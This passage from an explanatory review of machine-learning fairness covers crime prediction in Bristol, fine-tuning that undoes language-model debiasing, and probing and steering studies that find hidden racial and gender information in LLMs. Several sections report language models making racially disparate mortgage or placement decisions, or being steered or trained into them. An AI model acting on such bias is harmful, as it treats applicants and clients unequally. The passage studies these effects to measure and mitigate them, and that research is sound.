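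Other methods also depend on knowing something about the change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that many existing guarantees cover only particular kinds of change or require the developer to know the future population. A more cautious approach is to calculate the worst gap in any population that differs only slightly from the sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) tested this by drawing 1,000 records from a credit dataset 10,000 times. The worst-case figure usually exceeded the true gap, but it does not account for larger changes in the population.

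Evidence from lending suggests that fairness gaps vary over time. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the equal opportunity gap by race ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08 across test years. The largest changes came in 2020–2021, but the study simulated the recession conditions for those years, so it is weak evidence of how much gaps vary in practice.

### Crime prediction in Bristol

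Bo and colleagues tested whether common debiasing methods work on a city's crime data as it changes from year to year. They combined Bristol City Council figures for 34 wards (electoral districts) from 2016 to 2022. Their models predicted the number of recorded crimes of a given type per 1,000 residents from data on jobs, school pupils, youth offenders and the make-up of the population. They excluded linear regression from the fairness analysis because it predicted poorly, which left a small neural network, a decision tree, and two methods that combine many trees, random forest and gradient boosting.

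Each model was trained on data from 2016–2021 and tested on data from 2022. For comparison, each was also trained on a random 80% of the rows from all years and tested on the rest. The dataset has 2,481 rows, about ten for each ward and year, so under the random split the training data usually included other rows from the same ward and year as each test row.

To measure fairness, Bo and colleagues used six race features and six religion features, such as the share of Chinese or Muslim residents. For each feature, they put wards into a low or high group, with the boundary halfway between the lowest and highest shares in the city. The gap is the difference in average prediction error:

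gap = |average error in low wards − average error in high wards|

The models were much less accurate in some kinds of ward. The random forest's predictions for 2022 were off by an average of 3.49 crimes per 1,000 residents overall, but by 17.18 in wards with a high share of Chinese residents and 2.70 elsewhere. Chinese residents made up less than 1% of the population in most wards and 7.6% in Central ward, which puts the boundary between the two groups at about 4%. The high group must therefore have contained very few wards, possibly only Central, so the gap may have more to do with predicting crime in a city centre than with Chinese residents.

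The researchers tried four mitigations. Oversampling duplicates rows from the smaller group, and perturbation adds random noise to the duplicates. MixUp blends pairs of rows from the same group into artificial ones. Reweighting gives the smaller group's rows more influence in training. The published results cover four features, four models and four methods, so there are 64 results for each split. Bo and colleagues counted a method as effective if it reduced the gap by more than 25%. Only nine results qualified:

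| Test data | Feature | Model | Method | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chinese | Random forest | MixUp | 14.48 | 9.77 |
| 2022 | Middle Eastern | Random forest | MixUp | 7.47 | 5.54 |
| 2022 | Middle Eastern | Neural network | Reweighting | 8.95 | 6.59 |
| Random | Chinese | Neural network | Oversampling | 13.50 | 9.35 |
| Random | Chinese | Neural network | MixUp | 13.50 | 9.27 |
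| Random | Chinese | Gradient boosting | Oversampling | 19.04 | 13.77 |
| Random | Chinese | Gradient boosting | Reweighting | 19.04 | 14.20 |
| Random | Christian | Decision tree | Perturbation | 2.66 | 1.75 |
| Random | Buddhist | Neural network | MixUp | 4.75 | 3.56 |

The paper's own tally by model adds up to ten, because it credits the decision tree with two successes instead of one.

After mitigation, the gap widened in 36 of the 64 results under each split. Many of the changes were small, but in the 2022 test, reweighting the decision tree raised the gap for the Chinese feature from 11.51 to 45.41, and perturbation raised the neural network's gap for the Buddhist feature from 3.59 to 10.45.

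Bo and colleagues attribute the failures to the data. More than half of the features had changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed the rules on free school meals in 2018, and the share of eligible pupils then rose. Recorded crime fell during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The census takes place once a decade, so the race and religion figures, which came from the 2021 census, could not show how wards had changed. The researchers also point to accumulated historical bias. Removing every race and religion feature left the neural network's gap for the Chinese feature at about 13.5, because data on jobs and pupils acted as proxies.

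These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them separately. Change over time can't be the whole explanation, because the random split largely removes its effect and 58 of that split's 64 results still missed the 25% mark. The small number of wards may matter as much, since duplicating or reweighting rows from the same few wards adds no information about other places.

The results are also indirect evidence about fairness constraints, because all four methods change the training data or its weights and none requires the model to keep the gap below a limit. The gap compares predictions with recorded crime, so a model that predicted the records perfectly would have a gap of zero even if police recorded crimes twice as readily in some wards. It also ignores whether the model predicts too much crime or too little, though these errors could have opposite effects on where police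 go. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the results come from only one city, Bristol.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can satisfy a fairness rule for each attribute separately but violate it for combinations of them. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model flags 40% of Black men and 40% of white women but only 10% of Black women and 10% of white men. It flags 25% of each race and 25% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity on both attributes, although it flags Black men at four times the rate of white men.

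Bo and colleagues looked for such patterns in Bristol. The neural network's average error on the random split differed by only 0.46 between wards with high and low African shares. But when they compared wards with more and fewer members of each religion, the differences in error averaged 4.46 among wards with a high African share and 0.43 among those with a low share. The researchers conclude that checking one attribute at a time can hide serious unfairness. The measured differences are between neighbourhoods, so they can't show how a model treats individual African Muslims. The comparison also involved no mitigation.

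Cherepanova and colleagues found that bias mitigation for one attribute coincided with wider gaps on another. In the X-ray study, a penalty that equalised the training loss for men and women cut the difference between their test scores for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but widened the differences between age groups. This result is tentative because it comes from the same 234 images. The evidence is better for the face recognition network with the special rule for women. On a separate set of photographs labelled by race, its accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for Asian faces, which the original network already recognised least well, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.

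If a developer applies the fairness constraint to every combination of race, sex and age, the model is more likely to satisfy it in training and violate it on new data, because each combination contains fewer people than the groups it comes from.

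## How fine-tuning can override earlier debiasing

Language models are usually trained further after debiasing, often by another organisation that adapts the model to its own task. If that training has no fairness term, the model moves towards whatever fits the new data best, including any differences between groups in the labels.

### What happens when the penalty is gone

Suppose a developer debiases a model with the kind of penalty described earlier:

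L₁(w) + χ · g(w)²

Here L₁ is the loss on the original data and g is the gap between the groups. A second organisation then fine-tunes the model on its own records, minimising only:

L₂(w)

When the first training ends, its two terms are in balance. Any small change to the parameters that would lower L₁ by widening the gap would raise the penalty by the same amount:

∇L₁(w) = −2χ · g(w) · ∇g(w)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. If the new records resemble the old ones, L₂ and L₁ have similar gradients, so the first update without the penalty moves the parameters in the direction 2χ · g(w) · ∇g(w), which widens the gap.

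A model with a single parameter shows how quickly this can happen. Let the parameter w be the gap, meaning the difference in the share of each group that the model flags. The original records have a gap of 20 percentage points, so L₁ = (w − 0.20)². With χ = 9, the two-term loss is lowest at w = 0.02, a gap of two points. The new records have a gap of 30 points, so L₂ = (w − 0.30)². If each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the minimum of L₂, the gap reaches 7 points after two updates, 20 after ten and almost 30 after fifty. If the second organisation had kept the penalty, the gap would have settled at three points.

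Fine-tuning doesn't always undo debiasing. If the new labels had no gap, the same updates would shrink the remaining two points. If the new data had nothing to do with w, the loss would be flat in that direction and the gap would not change. Some debiasing can also survive because training stops early. The result for a real model therefore depends mostly on the new data and how long training lasts. Deleting race from the inputs gives little protection, because the model can use proxies or group information it still encodes.

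### Early experiments

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this sequence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current ones. Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", because they learn to associate the names of groups with hate. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the influence of those names during a first round of fine-tuning:

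loss + α · Σ φ(word)²

Here φ is how much removing the word from the sentence changes the model's prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then replaced the model's final classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model without the penalty on a second set of posts. The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

To measure bias, they used 77,000 template sentences that mention different groups. For each group they compared the rate of false alarms with the overall rate, then added up the differences, so a lower total is better:

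| First dataset, then second | Second dataset only | Both, no penalty | Both, penalty on first only | Second only, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Some of the debiasing persisted, particularly when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the extra training data. Training on Stormfront first, without any penalty, reduced the total on Gab from 20.0 to 14.0. Adding the penalty to that first round reduced it by only another 1.8, which is less than the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty during the final round worked much better in all three cases.

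Jin and colleagues also looked at why any debiasing survived. The penalty had reduced both the influence of group names and the gradient of that influence, so the first updates of the second round hardly changed it. In the equation above, the two sides balanced because both were small. This is most likely when a model can do its task well without using group names. If the labels differ between groups, as they do in arrest records, ignoring group membership makes the model less accurate on the records, and the gradient will be larger.

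Results on other tasks were mixed. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English. A model debiased while training on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another correctly left 81.2% of such tweets unflagged, compared with 79.0% for a model that went through the same two rounds of training without debiasing. Another test measured how well models identify the person a pronoun refers to. The gap in scores between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them was 9.3 points for the debiased model, 10.5 for the model trained without debiasing, and 8.0 for a model that skipped the first round of training.

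Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies, and to detect toxicity in nearly 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word representations, replaced all its parameters with random ones, or applied SentDebias, which estimates which part of a representation encodes gender and subtracts it.

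These changes greatly altered the model's associations before fine-tuning but had little effect on its decisions afterwards. For example, SentDebias weakened the association between occupations and pronouns, but after fine-tuning the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even with SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of disparities across occupations was almost the same as without debiasing (correlation 0.96). A model with random parameters, which had learned no stereotypes from pretraining, also showed a pattern very similar to the pretrained model's after fine-tuning (correlation 0.93).

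The result was slightly different on the toxicity task, where starting from noisy or random parameters modestly reduced the typical bias against comments that mention a group. But the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

Steed and colleagues used a regression to predict the disparity in each occupation from the model's bias before fine-tuning and the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the rate at which the model recognised women relative to men. A reduction in the earlier bias as large as SentDebias had achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, a 10% increase in the share of a group's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, while a large increase in the model's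 earlier negative associations was associated with 3.7% more.

When the researchers balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the disparities hardly changed, although the correlations in the regression might suggest they would. The researchers point out that such counts are only a rough measure of bias in a dataset, because balancing them leaves the wording of each biography unchanged. A developer who balances the number of arrests by race could have the same problem, since the remaining records would still contain the same addresses and prior convictions.

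The debiasing method may also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. SentDebias edits the model's representations without reference to any task, whereas Jin and colleagues penalised the same kind of error they later measured. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) compared several methods after fine-tuning on the biographies. The gap in recognition rates between men and women was 1.189 for BERT, another early language model, and 1.180 for BERT with SentDebias. MABEL reduced it to 0.599, and the paper's own addition to MABEL reduced it to 0.455. Debiasing before fine-tuning can therefore help more than the experiments with SentDebias suggest, but even the best method left more than a third of the gap.

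### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning data can weaken a model's fairness even if it contains no prejudice. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) on two widely used collections of cleaned, helpful conversations. They used four parameter-efficient methods: LoRA, IA³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. IA³ learns numbers that strengthen or weaken some of the signals inside the network. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the network unchanged and learn extra input placed before the user's text. The researchers discarded 29 models that had broken down, leaving 235 to test.

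Each model received 15,876 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion and disability. One question describes a boy and a girl who stay behind to talk to their maths teacher, then asks who is bad at maths. Without more context, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version makes clear that the boy is struggling.

Accuracy fell in both versions, and fell more when the context was missing. In a quarter of the results, accuracy without context fell by at least 13 percentage points. The table gives the size of the decline relative to the original model. A common guideline treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A dash means no statistically significant change.

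| | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.62 | – |
| IA³ | – | – |
| Prompt-Tuning | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P-Tuning | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Llama | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Gemma | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | – | – |

A model can become less accurate without favouring the stereotype, for example if it stops answering "unknown" and picks the boy or the girl at random. Taraghi and colleagues measured the preference for stereotyped answers separately from accuracy. Across all models, this preference did not change significantly when the context was missing, and it rose only slightly when the context was present (an effect size of 0.26). The clearest exception was race, where accuracy fell and the stereotyped preference rose when the context was present, each with an effect size of 0.57.

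After fine-tuning, scores tended to fall most on the kinds of bias that the original models had handled best. This could mean that fine-tuning erodes the earlier alignment, although the highest scores also have the most room to fall. Fine-tuning on programming exercises caused a similar decline, so the problem isn't specific to conversational data. Training on both a better and a worse answer to each question did less damage than training on good answers alone.

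### LoRA and fairness

Taraghi and colleagues recommend LoRA and IA³ over the two prompt methods, but their fairness results support IA³ much more clearly than LoRA. IA³ was significantly better than LoRA at preserving accuracy without context, and LoRA's overall fairness scores did not differ significantly from those of either prompt method. LoRA did better than both prompt methods on racial stereotypes when context was present.

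Their study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* did. It tested both on hate speech detection, face classification, translation and a task in which language models guess a reviewer's gender. LoRA was not consistently less fair, and the result could depend on the fairness measure. On one set of face images, for example, LoRA had a larger equalised odds gap than full fine-tuning but a similar demographic parity gap. Changing the rank, which controls how many numbers LoRA trains, made little difference to fairness.

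Even a low-rank update can change how a model treats groups, because a gap between two groups can be simple to learn. If one direction in the model's internal representation distinguishes the groups, a rank-1 update is enough to raise the score of everyone on one side of it. A low rank limits the complexity of the changes, but they can still be unfair. The limit on complexity may also explain why *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* found that low ranks kept toxicity that fine-tuning was supposed to remove. Removing toxic language from many contexts probably takes a more complicated change than adding a penalty for one group.

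### When good advice becomes discrimination

In other cases the model learns a lesson that is right in one setting and applies it in another where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 questions and answers about farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. It then asked the models 1,000 questions about people, in settings such as the workplace, where choosing by sex would be discrimination, and used another language model to judge the answers.

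| Model | Failures before fine-tuning | Failures after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% |

The effect depended on the subject of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on advice about sharing research data, failures on the gender questions stayed between 2.0% and 5.3%. On three general tests of harmful behaviour, the models trained on animal breeding gave bad answers at most 3.3% of the time, about the same as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

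Bakman and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the models' internal representations. Before fine-tuning, the models represented the questions about animals and those about people similarly, possibly because the questions had a similar structure. Fine-tuning then shifted both sets of representations in the same direction, which triggered the same behaviour.

The researchers built the two sets of questions to be alike, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they report the same effect in an existing fine-tuning dataset. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the test questions reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Mixing in up to four general safety examples for every training example did not reliably help, while adding correct answers from the affected subject did. A developer would have to know which subject was at risk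 before choosing those answers.

### Fine-tuning on real decisions and biased text

Historical records differ from these conversations because the labels themselves may reflect unequal treatment. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied such records from a nonprofit that works with homeless people. They gave Llama models descriptions of 471 clients and asked the models to predict the best housing placement each client would reach by 2021, from remaining on the street to permanent supportive housing. Some versions of the descriptions included a summary of outreach workers' notes.

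For each type of placement, the researchers calculated how often a model was right about people who had actually received it. They then compared each race and gender with the overall rate. The table shows the average and largest differences, in percentage points, for the model with 70 billion parameters and for a conventional random forest:

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
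| Llama, not fine-tuned | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with summaries and emphasis on earlier placement | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |

The model fine-tuned without summaries was the most accurate of all those tested and among the least fair. The model fine-tuned with summaries was fairer but slightly less accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with summaries can improve both accuracy and fairness because they compare that model with the random forest. It was more accurate and fairer than the random forest.

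The improvement was fragile. When the researchers told the model with summaries to pay attention to the most predictive feature, the client's best placement before 2019, the model's accuracy stayed the same but the largest gap rose from 9.7 to 47.0 points. They suggest that emphasising one historically predictive feature can reintroduce bias, because earlier placements reflect unequal access to housing.

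These figures are very uncertain. The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 71 people, with about four men for every woman. That left some 14 women across four types of placement, so one person could change a rate by many points. The difference in accuracy between the fine-tuned models with and without summaries amounts to about one client. The small gaps before fine-tuning also mean little, because that model was wrong about more than three-quarters of clients. It had not been debiased specifically for this task, so the audit shows that fine-tuning on real decisions can widen gaps, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning undid an earlier correction.

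Several organisations can also fine-tune one model together. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy on its own private data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gave some participants text containing stereotypes and discriminatory language. A 33% proportion of biased data was enough to significantly affect the shared model. Bias scores were 5 to 7% higher when biased and neutral data were mixed than when they were kept separate. One common method of combining the changes produced bias scores up to 15% lower than another. Nobody can inspect all the participants' data, so a participant with clean records may receive a biased model without knowing where the bias came from.

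### Does a debiased base model stay debiased?

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning is much less of a threat. It introduces BiasUnlearn, a debiasing method that trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and sentences that contradict the stereotype more likely. A third term in the loss keeps the model's behaviour on unrelated text close to the original. StereoSet measures how often a model rates the stereotyped version of a sentence as more likely, so an unbiased model would score 50%. BiasUnlearn reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 67.7% to 51.7%.

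The method uses LoRA, which stores the debiasing as a separate set of weight changes that can be added to another model of the same architecture and size. The researchers trained these changes on the base versions of Llama and Mistral, then added them to the chat versions, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Llama chat model's score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%, and the Mistral chat model's fell from 65.2% to 53.6%. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that bias becomes fixed during pretraining, that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify it, and that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will also be essentially unbiased.

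The transfer result doesn't establish the last of these claims, because the debiasing came after the companies had finished fine-tuning. No later training could work against it. The order matters in the one-parameter example, where debiasing reduced the gap from 20 points to 2, a shift of −18. Adding that shift to a model that had already learned a gap of 30 from the new records would leave a gap of 12. Debiasing first and then fine-tuning on the new records would leave a gap of 30, erasing the correction.

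Some evidence supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning leaves stereotypes mostly unchanged. The Llama base model preferred stereotyped sentences 67.7% of the time and its chat version 66.0%, while the base and chat versions of Mistral both scored 65.2%. But the general instructions and conversations used to train chatbots contain little that would shift those preferences in either direction, like the data in the example where the loss was flat.

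Other kinds of fine-tuning do change such scores. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on text without gender-specific words brought a model's StereoSet score to 50, apparently because the model forgot some of what it had learned. Zhao and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a similar test that Liu and colleagues also used, and found that biased text from some participants significantly affected the shared model. Steed and colleagues repeated their test of word associations after fine-tuning and found that the fine-tuning data explained almost all of the results, while the model's earlier associations explained very little. Their models were older and smaller, so the comparison isn't exact, but their result contradicts the claim that ordinary fine-tuning cannot alter these associations.

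However, the two sides mostly measure different things. StereoSet measures which of two sentences a model rates as more likely. The biography and housing experiments measure how often a model makes the right decision about members of different groups, and the maths-teacher questions partly test whether it acknowledges uncertainty. A model could keep a perfect StereoSet score and still learn from arrest records that people from certain postcodes are likely to be arrested again, because learning that pattern doesn't require it to prefer any stereotyped sentence. The claim that a debiased base model stays debiased is therefore plausible for stereotypes in language after fine-tuning on neutral text, but it has little support for decisions learned from biased labels.

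### Protecting the debiasing

One way to protect earlier debiasing is to store it in a separate part of the model and freeze that part. Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, trained a small set of parameters on text in which they had swapped words such as "he" and "she". They then added these parameters to BERT and kept them fixed while they fine-tuned the rest of the model on biographies or on Gab posts. They also tried debiasing the whole model and then fine-tuning all of it. Lower numbers are better in all three columns, and the two columns for hate speech compare false alarms for posts that mention racial groups with the overall rate:

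| Method | Biographies: gender gap | Hate speech: Gab posts | Hate speech: template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 13.05 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Whole model debiased, then fine-tuned | 12.86 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Frozen prompt | 11.98 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Frozen sparse parameters | 12.04 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Frozen adapter | 13.22 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Frozen LoRA | 13.67 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Debiasing the whole model first had almost no effect, which is consistent with Steed and colleagues' findings. The frozen prompt, a few learned inputs at the start of the text, did best but reduced the gap in the biographies by only about a point. Frozen LoRA slightly widened that gap. All four frozen methods reduced bias on the Gab posts. None reduced it on the template sentences, which showed almost no bias to begin with, and two methods increased it there.

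Agarwal and colleagues hoped that the frozen parameters would stop the model from learning new bias, but freezing them cannot guarantee this while the rest of the model can change. For example, if the debiasing is in LoRA's BA and BA stays fixed, fine-tuning can still change W enough to cancel BA. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not address bias in the labels, which is the main problem with historical records.

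The opposite arrangement freezes the original model and trains only the added parameters. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* debiased models this way. Training small added modules, less than 0.3% of BERT's parameters, reduced BERT's StereoSet score for gender from 60.3% to 56.0%, slightly better than retraining the whole model. The methods worked less well for race and religion, possibly because swapping words is harder when there are more than two groups. Freezing the original model protects what it already knows during debiasing, but offers no protection if someone later fine-tunes the combined model.

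Freezing most of the model during later fine-tuning can also increase bias or reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues froze everything except the final classification layer. When the debiased model moved from Stormfront to Gab, this reduced the bias total from 12.2 to 7.8 but also lowered accuracy. When it moved from Gab to Stormfront, the total rose from 6.9 to 8.2. In the dialect test, the share of harmless tweets handled correctly fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with few trainable parameters relies on simple cues, which can include group names or dialect words.

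The more direct solution is to keep a fairness term in the loss during fine-tuning, as in the last column of the hate speech results. This penalty reduced the F1 score from 49.6 to 43.4 out of 100 on Gab, and from 53.7 to 51.5 on Stormfront. It also doesn't always work. In the dialect test, penalties during fine-tuning slightly reduced the share of harmless tweets the model handled correctly, from 78.8% to 77.5% or less, whereas debiasing on a different dataset beforehand had raised it. The organisation that does the fine-tuning also needs to choose a fairness measure and know which group each person belongs to, or at least which words to penalise.

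None of these studies fine-tuned a debiased language model on crime records. The mechanism gives good reason to expect that doing so would undo much of the debiasing, because the labels in such records can differ sharply between groups, as they did for drug arrests in Manhattan. How much would be lost, and how quickly, is unknown. Keeping a fairness constraint during fine-tuning would stop the model from simply reproducing that difference, but a constraint that relies on recorded arrests would still be affected by the wrong labels described earlier.

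## What fairness training leaves inside the model

A model can treat two groups equally and still contain information about who belongs to which. Suppose a lender's model computes a number c for an applicant's credit quality and a number s that is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. It then calculates:

score = c + k · s

If k = 0, two applicants with the same credit quality get the same score regardless of group, so a test of the outputs will find no bias. But the model still computes s, so fine-tuning on biased records only has to change k to bring the bias back. A model that did not compute s would first have to learn to tell the groups apart.

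### Detecting group membership with a probe

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as a person's race, from the activations alone. The simplest kind uses a weighted sum:

P(group B) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples. If the groups are the same size and the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain the information. If it is right only half the time, they may still contain it in a form that this probe can't detect.

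Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, applied this idea to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by comparing it with the difference between "he" and "she":

bias = word · (he − she)

One debiasing method altered already trained word embeddings to remove gender bias from words with no inherent gender, such as "nurse". Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single number, which developers could then discard.

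Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with a gender before debiasing, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the original association of 88.9% of the test words after the first debiasing method, compared with 98.3% without debiasing. It identified 96.5% after the second method, compared with 98.7% without debiasing.

The methods changed how words related to "he" and "she" but mostly preserved their relationships to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A model trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to penalise one of these words and extend the penalty to the others.

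Other researchers tried to remove the information during training. In adversarial removal, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a person's group from the main network's activations, while the main network learns to do its task and make those predictions fail. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Elazar and Goldberg (2018) among the early examples. The main network is trained only against that adversary, so a different probe may still recover the information afterwards.

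### Changing the activations

A probe can't show whether the information affects decisions. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add the average difference between the groups, μ, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h + α · μ

In ablation, they remove the part of the activations that lies along a direction v associated with the group:

h − (h · v) · v

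If ablation changes the decisions, the model was probably using the information. Steering gives weaker evidence because a large α can add a much bigger difference than normally occurs in the model.

### Hidden racial information in mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used steering to study mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, approve or deny each application.

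Gemma's approval rates were almost equal, at 27.27% for applications with white names and 27.13% for those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also showed no bias in their decisions.

In Gemma, the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and then suppresses it. But the activations themselves also grow. The difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew only about as fast as they did between those layers.

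For the steering tests, the researchers selected 100 pairs, including 32 white-name applications that Gemma had approved. When they pushed the activations for those 32 towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24, almost all the approvals became denials at the highest strength, α = 40. Steering in early or late layers had little effect. But when they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, all 32 approvals became denials at α = 10. The late layers still contain information that can change a decision, although the model barely responds to it there.

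The effect depended on the direction and the model:

| Model | Decisions without steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Equal | Reversed approvals of white-name applications, mainly in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Equal | Most effective on Black-name applications, in later layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal | No reliable reversals |

Llama's outputs became incoherent under steering, so its result doesn't show that the model is robust.

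In Gemma, pushing denied Black-name applications towards the white average rarely produced approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden bias. But their comparison changes both the direction of the push and the model's original decision, so Gemma may just be easier to push into denying than into approving. Pushing denied white-name applications towards the Black average rarely produced approvals either. A better comparison would push approved Black-name applications towards the white average. The study included this test, but the result is unclear because the paper appears to mislabel the test as starting from denials.

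The steering was also much stronger than the normal effect of changing a name. At layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a difference about 40% as large as the activations, while changing the name normally makes a difference of about 1%. As a placebo, the researchers steered with differences between names of the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. However, those differences were also much smaller, and the researchers don't report rescaling them to match. The study is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two sets of names internally and that strong steering along this difference can change its decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model associates Black applicants with bad credit.

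Tripathy and Buckmann also created bias without steering. They had another language model rewrite Gemma's instructions to produce a racial gap in approval rates without openly asking for one. The largest gap was between 37.6% approval for white names and 10.0% for Black names, and the smallest was less than two points. The most effective instructions drew attention to applicants' names. In a separate test, they used LoRA to train only 5,888 numbers in one layer, which produced a consistent gap. That training explicitly rewarded the model for denying applicants with Black names, so a model with no hidden bias could have learned the same rule from the names.

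Public Citizen's *study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes a study that tested several generations of models from three developers. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap, but the study suggests that such instructions may leave the underlying information in place.

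### Removing gender from the activations

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026), Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues used ablation, which gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information. They gave models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a woman, a man or neither. They then scored how strongly the gender varied between professions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the maximum).

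Removing the gender direction from Llama 3.1 8B reduced this score from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model had been using that direction to choose a gender. Fine-tuning on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias had a similar effect on the outputs. The score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17 on a scale from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). But the model's activations still separated stereotypically male and female professions more than a random direction would.

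When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have, the variation returned to 0.39. Removing the gender direction reduced it to 0.11. This test is limited evidence of remaining bias, because the researchers had in effect asked for old stereotypes and the model may have been complying. The results for bedtime stories are more worrying because the researchers didn't ask for stereotypes there. Fine-tuning still failed to reduce the bias in those stories, although it had worked on the short continuations and on reading exercises for English learners.

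### When a model fails to recognise race

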